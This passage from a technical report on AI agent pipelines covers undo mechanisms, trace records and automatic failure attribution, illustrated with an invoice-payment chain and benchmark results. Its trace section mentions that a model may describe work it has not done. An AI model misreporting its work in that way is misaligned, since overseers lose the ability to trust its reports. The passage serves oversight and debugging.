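Compensation also fails when circumstances outside the system have changed too much. A refund claim recovers nothing if a fraudster has emptied the account, a correction does not make a supplier forget a message it has read, and no later step can restore data if the only backups were deleted too. Even a reversible change can become harder to undo if another process builds on it. The five-plane paper warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, a clerk may already have deducted the €2,000 by hand when the bot claims it back.

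The compensating action needs protection too. A refund claim that times out can be sent twice, so it needs its own idempotency key. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a separate action requiring its own authorisation. Otherwise an attacker could use the undo function to move money.

### Undo and dry runs for AI agents

*POLAR* (2026) describes two of several recent systems that adapt these ideas to agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, then runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS uses an undo agent, which keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

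*RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, and the model may invent either. The invoice chain has only a few kinds of action, so developers can avoid this risk by writing and testing a compensating action for each one in advance.

A dry run predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. *POLAR* does part of this by looking for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call and blocking the call if it is not reversible enough. It compares the proposal with the current state but does not simulate the full result. For the invoice chain, a dry run could list the afternoon's payments before the bot makes them. The list would reveal a repeated payment or a total twice the usual size, but a €12,000 payment at the old price would look ordinary.

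*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. It also recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If each payment is recorded with its contract number and version, the company can find all the payments based on the superseded contract in one search and claim back the overpayments together.

### What the trace must record

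A trace is the record of one case as it moves through the chain. To find the faulty stage, an investigator needs to know what each stage received and what it produced.

| Part of the chain | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Query, search method, passages, contract versions and their dates | Did the search return the current contract? |
| Reasoning model | Model version, full input, output and order | Did the model misuse correct evidence? |
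| Checks | Each test, the values it compared and the result | Did a check miss the error or never run? |
| Approval | Approver, information displayed, decision and time | Could the approver have recognised the error? |
| Bot | Order received, idempotency key, status and the accounting system's own record | Did the payment match the order? |

The orchestrator should write this record, because a model may describe work it has not done. The trace should also preserve what the contract register contained at the time, since someone may correct the register before the investigation starts.

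An investigator can trace the €12,000 payment backwards. The payment matches the order, and the order follows correctly from the €12 price in the model's input, so the fault lies in the search or earlier. If the register listed the new contract that day, the search missed it or failed to filter out the old one. If the register did not list it, the search could not have detected the new contract, and the company needs to fix how it files contracts.

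The stage that reports an error may not have caused it. For example, if a bot cannot find a supplier because the model wrote the wrong number, retrying the bot will not help. Zhou and colleagues designed their exception handler to trace execution failures back to faulty reasoning, and demonstrated the approach in a case study of a single coding agent.

### How well automatic attribution works

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

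Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the main benchmark for tracing failures, in 2025. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives the comparable results on that benchmark as 51.1–54.3% for identifying the right agent but only 12.5–13.5% for identifying the right step. *DeFA* (2026) tested three newer models, which went through the benchmark's 184 failures step by step. The models found the exact step in 22–27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%.

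Better records make failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a model given only the agents' outputs identified the agent responsible for a failure in 51% of cases and the responsible step in 16%. Adding the inputs and system details raised these figures to 62% and 28%.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how agents use the information they receive. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the answer to its source would not reveal whether the program or the agent was at fault. BLADE estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then classifies the decision by whether it used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. It makes a final judgement based on the whole trace.

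Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,228 failed runs from five collections. Some failures occurred naturally, while the newer Who&When Pro created its failures by inserting an error into a successful run.

| Collection | Origin of the failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
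| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

On average, the method identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time. When the same model read the whole trace and picked a step, it was right 52.0% of the time, so the method added 5.6 percentage points. The 80.9% figure is probably too optimistic for real failures, given the results on natural ones. MetaGPT is the closest match to the invoice chain because it passes work along a pipeline, and the method still picked the wrong step there in about a third of cases.

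At that accuracy, a company can use automatic attribution to decide where an investigator should look first, but not which stage to change. Attribution costs about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs, which is cheap enough for this use.

Attribution can also fail in ways that a better model would not fix. Reid and colleagues note that the record may be incomplete, or that there may be no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The €12,000 payment could involve both problems. The supplier billed the old price, a clerk did not record that the old contract had ended, and the model accepted a price that two documents supported. The clerk's omission happened before the case opened, so it appears in the trace only if the orchestrator also saved the register's history.
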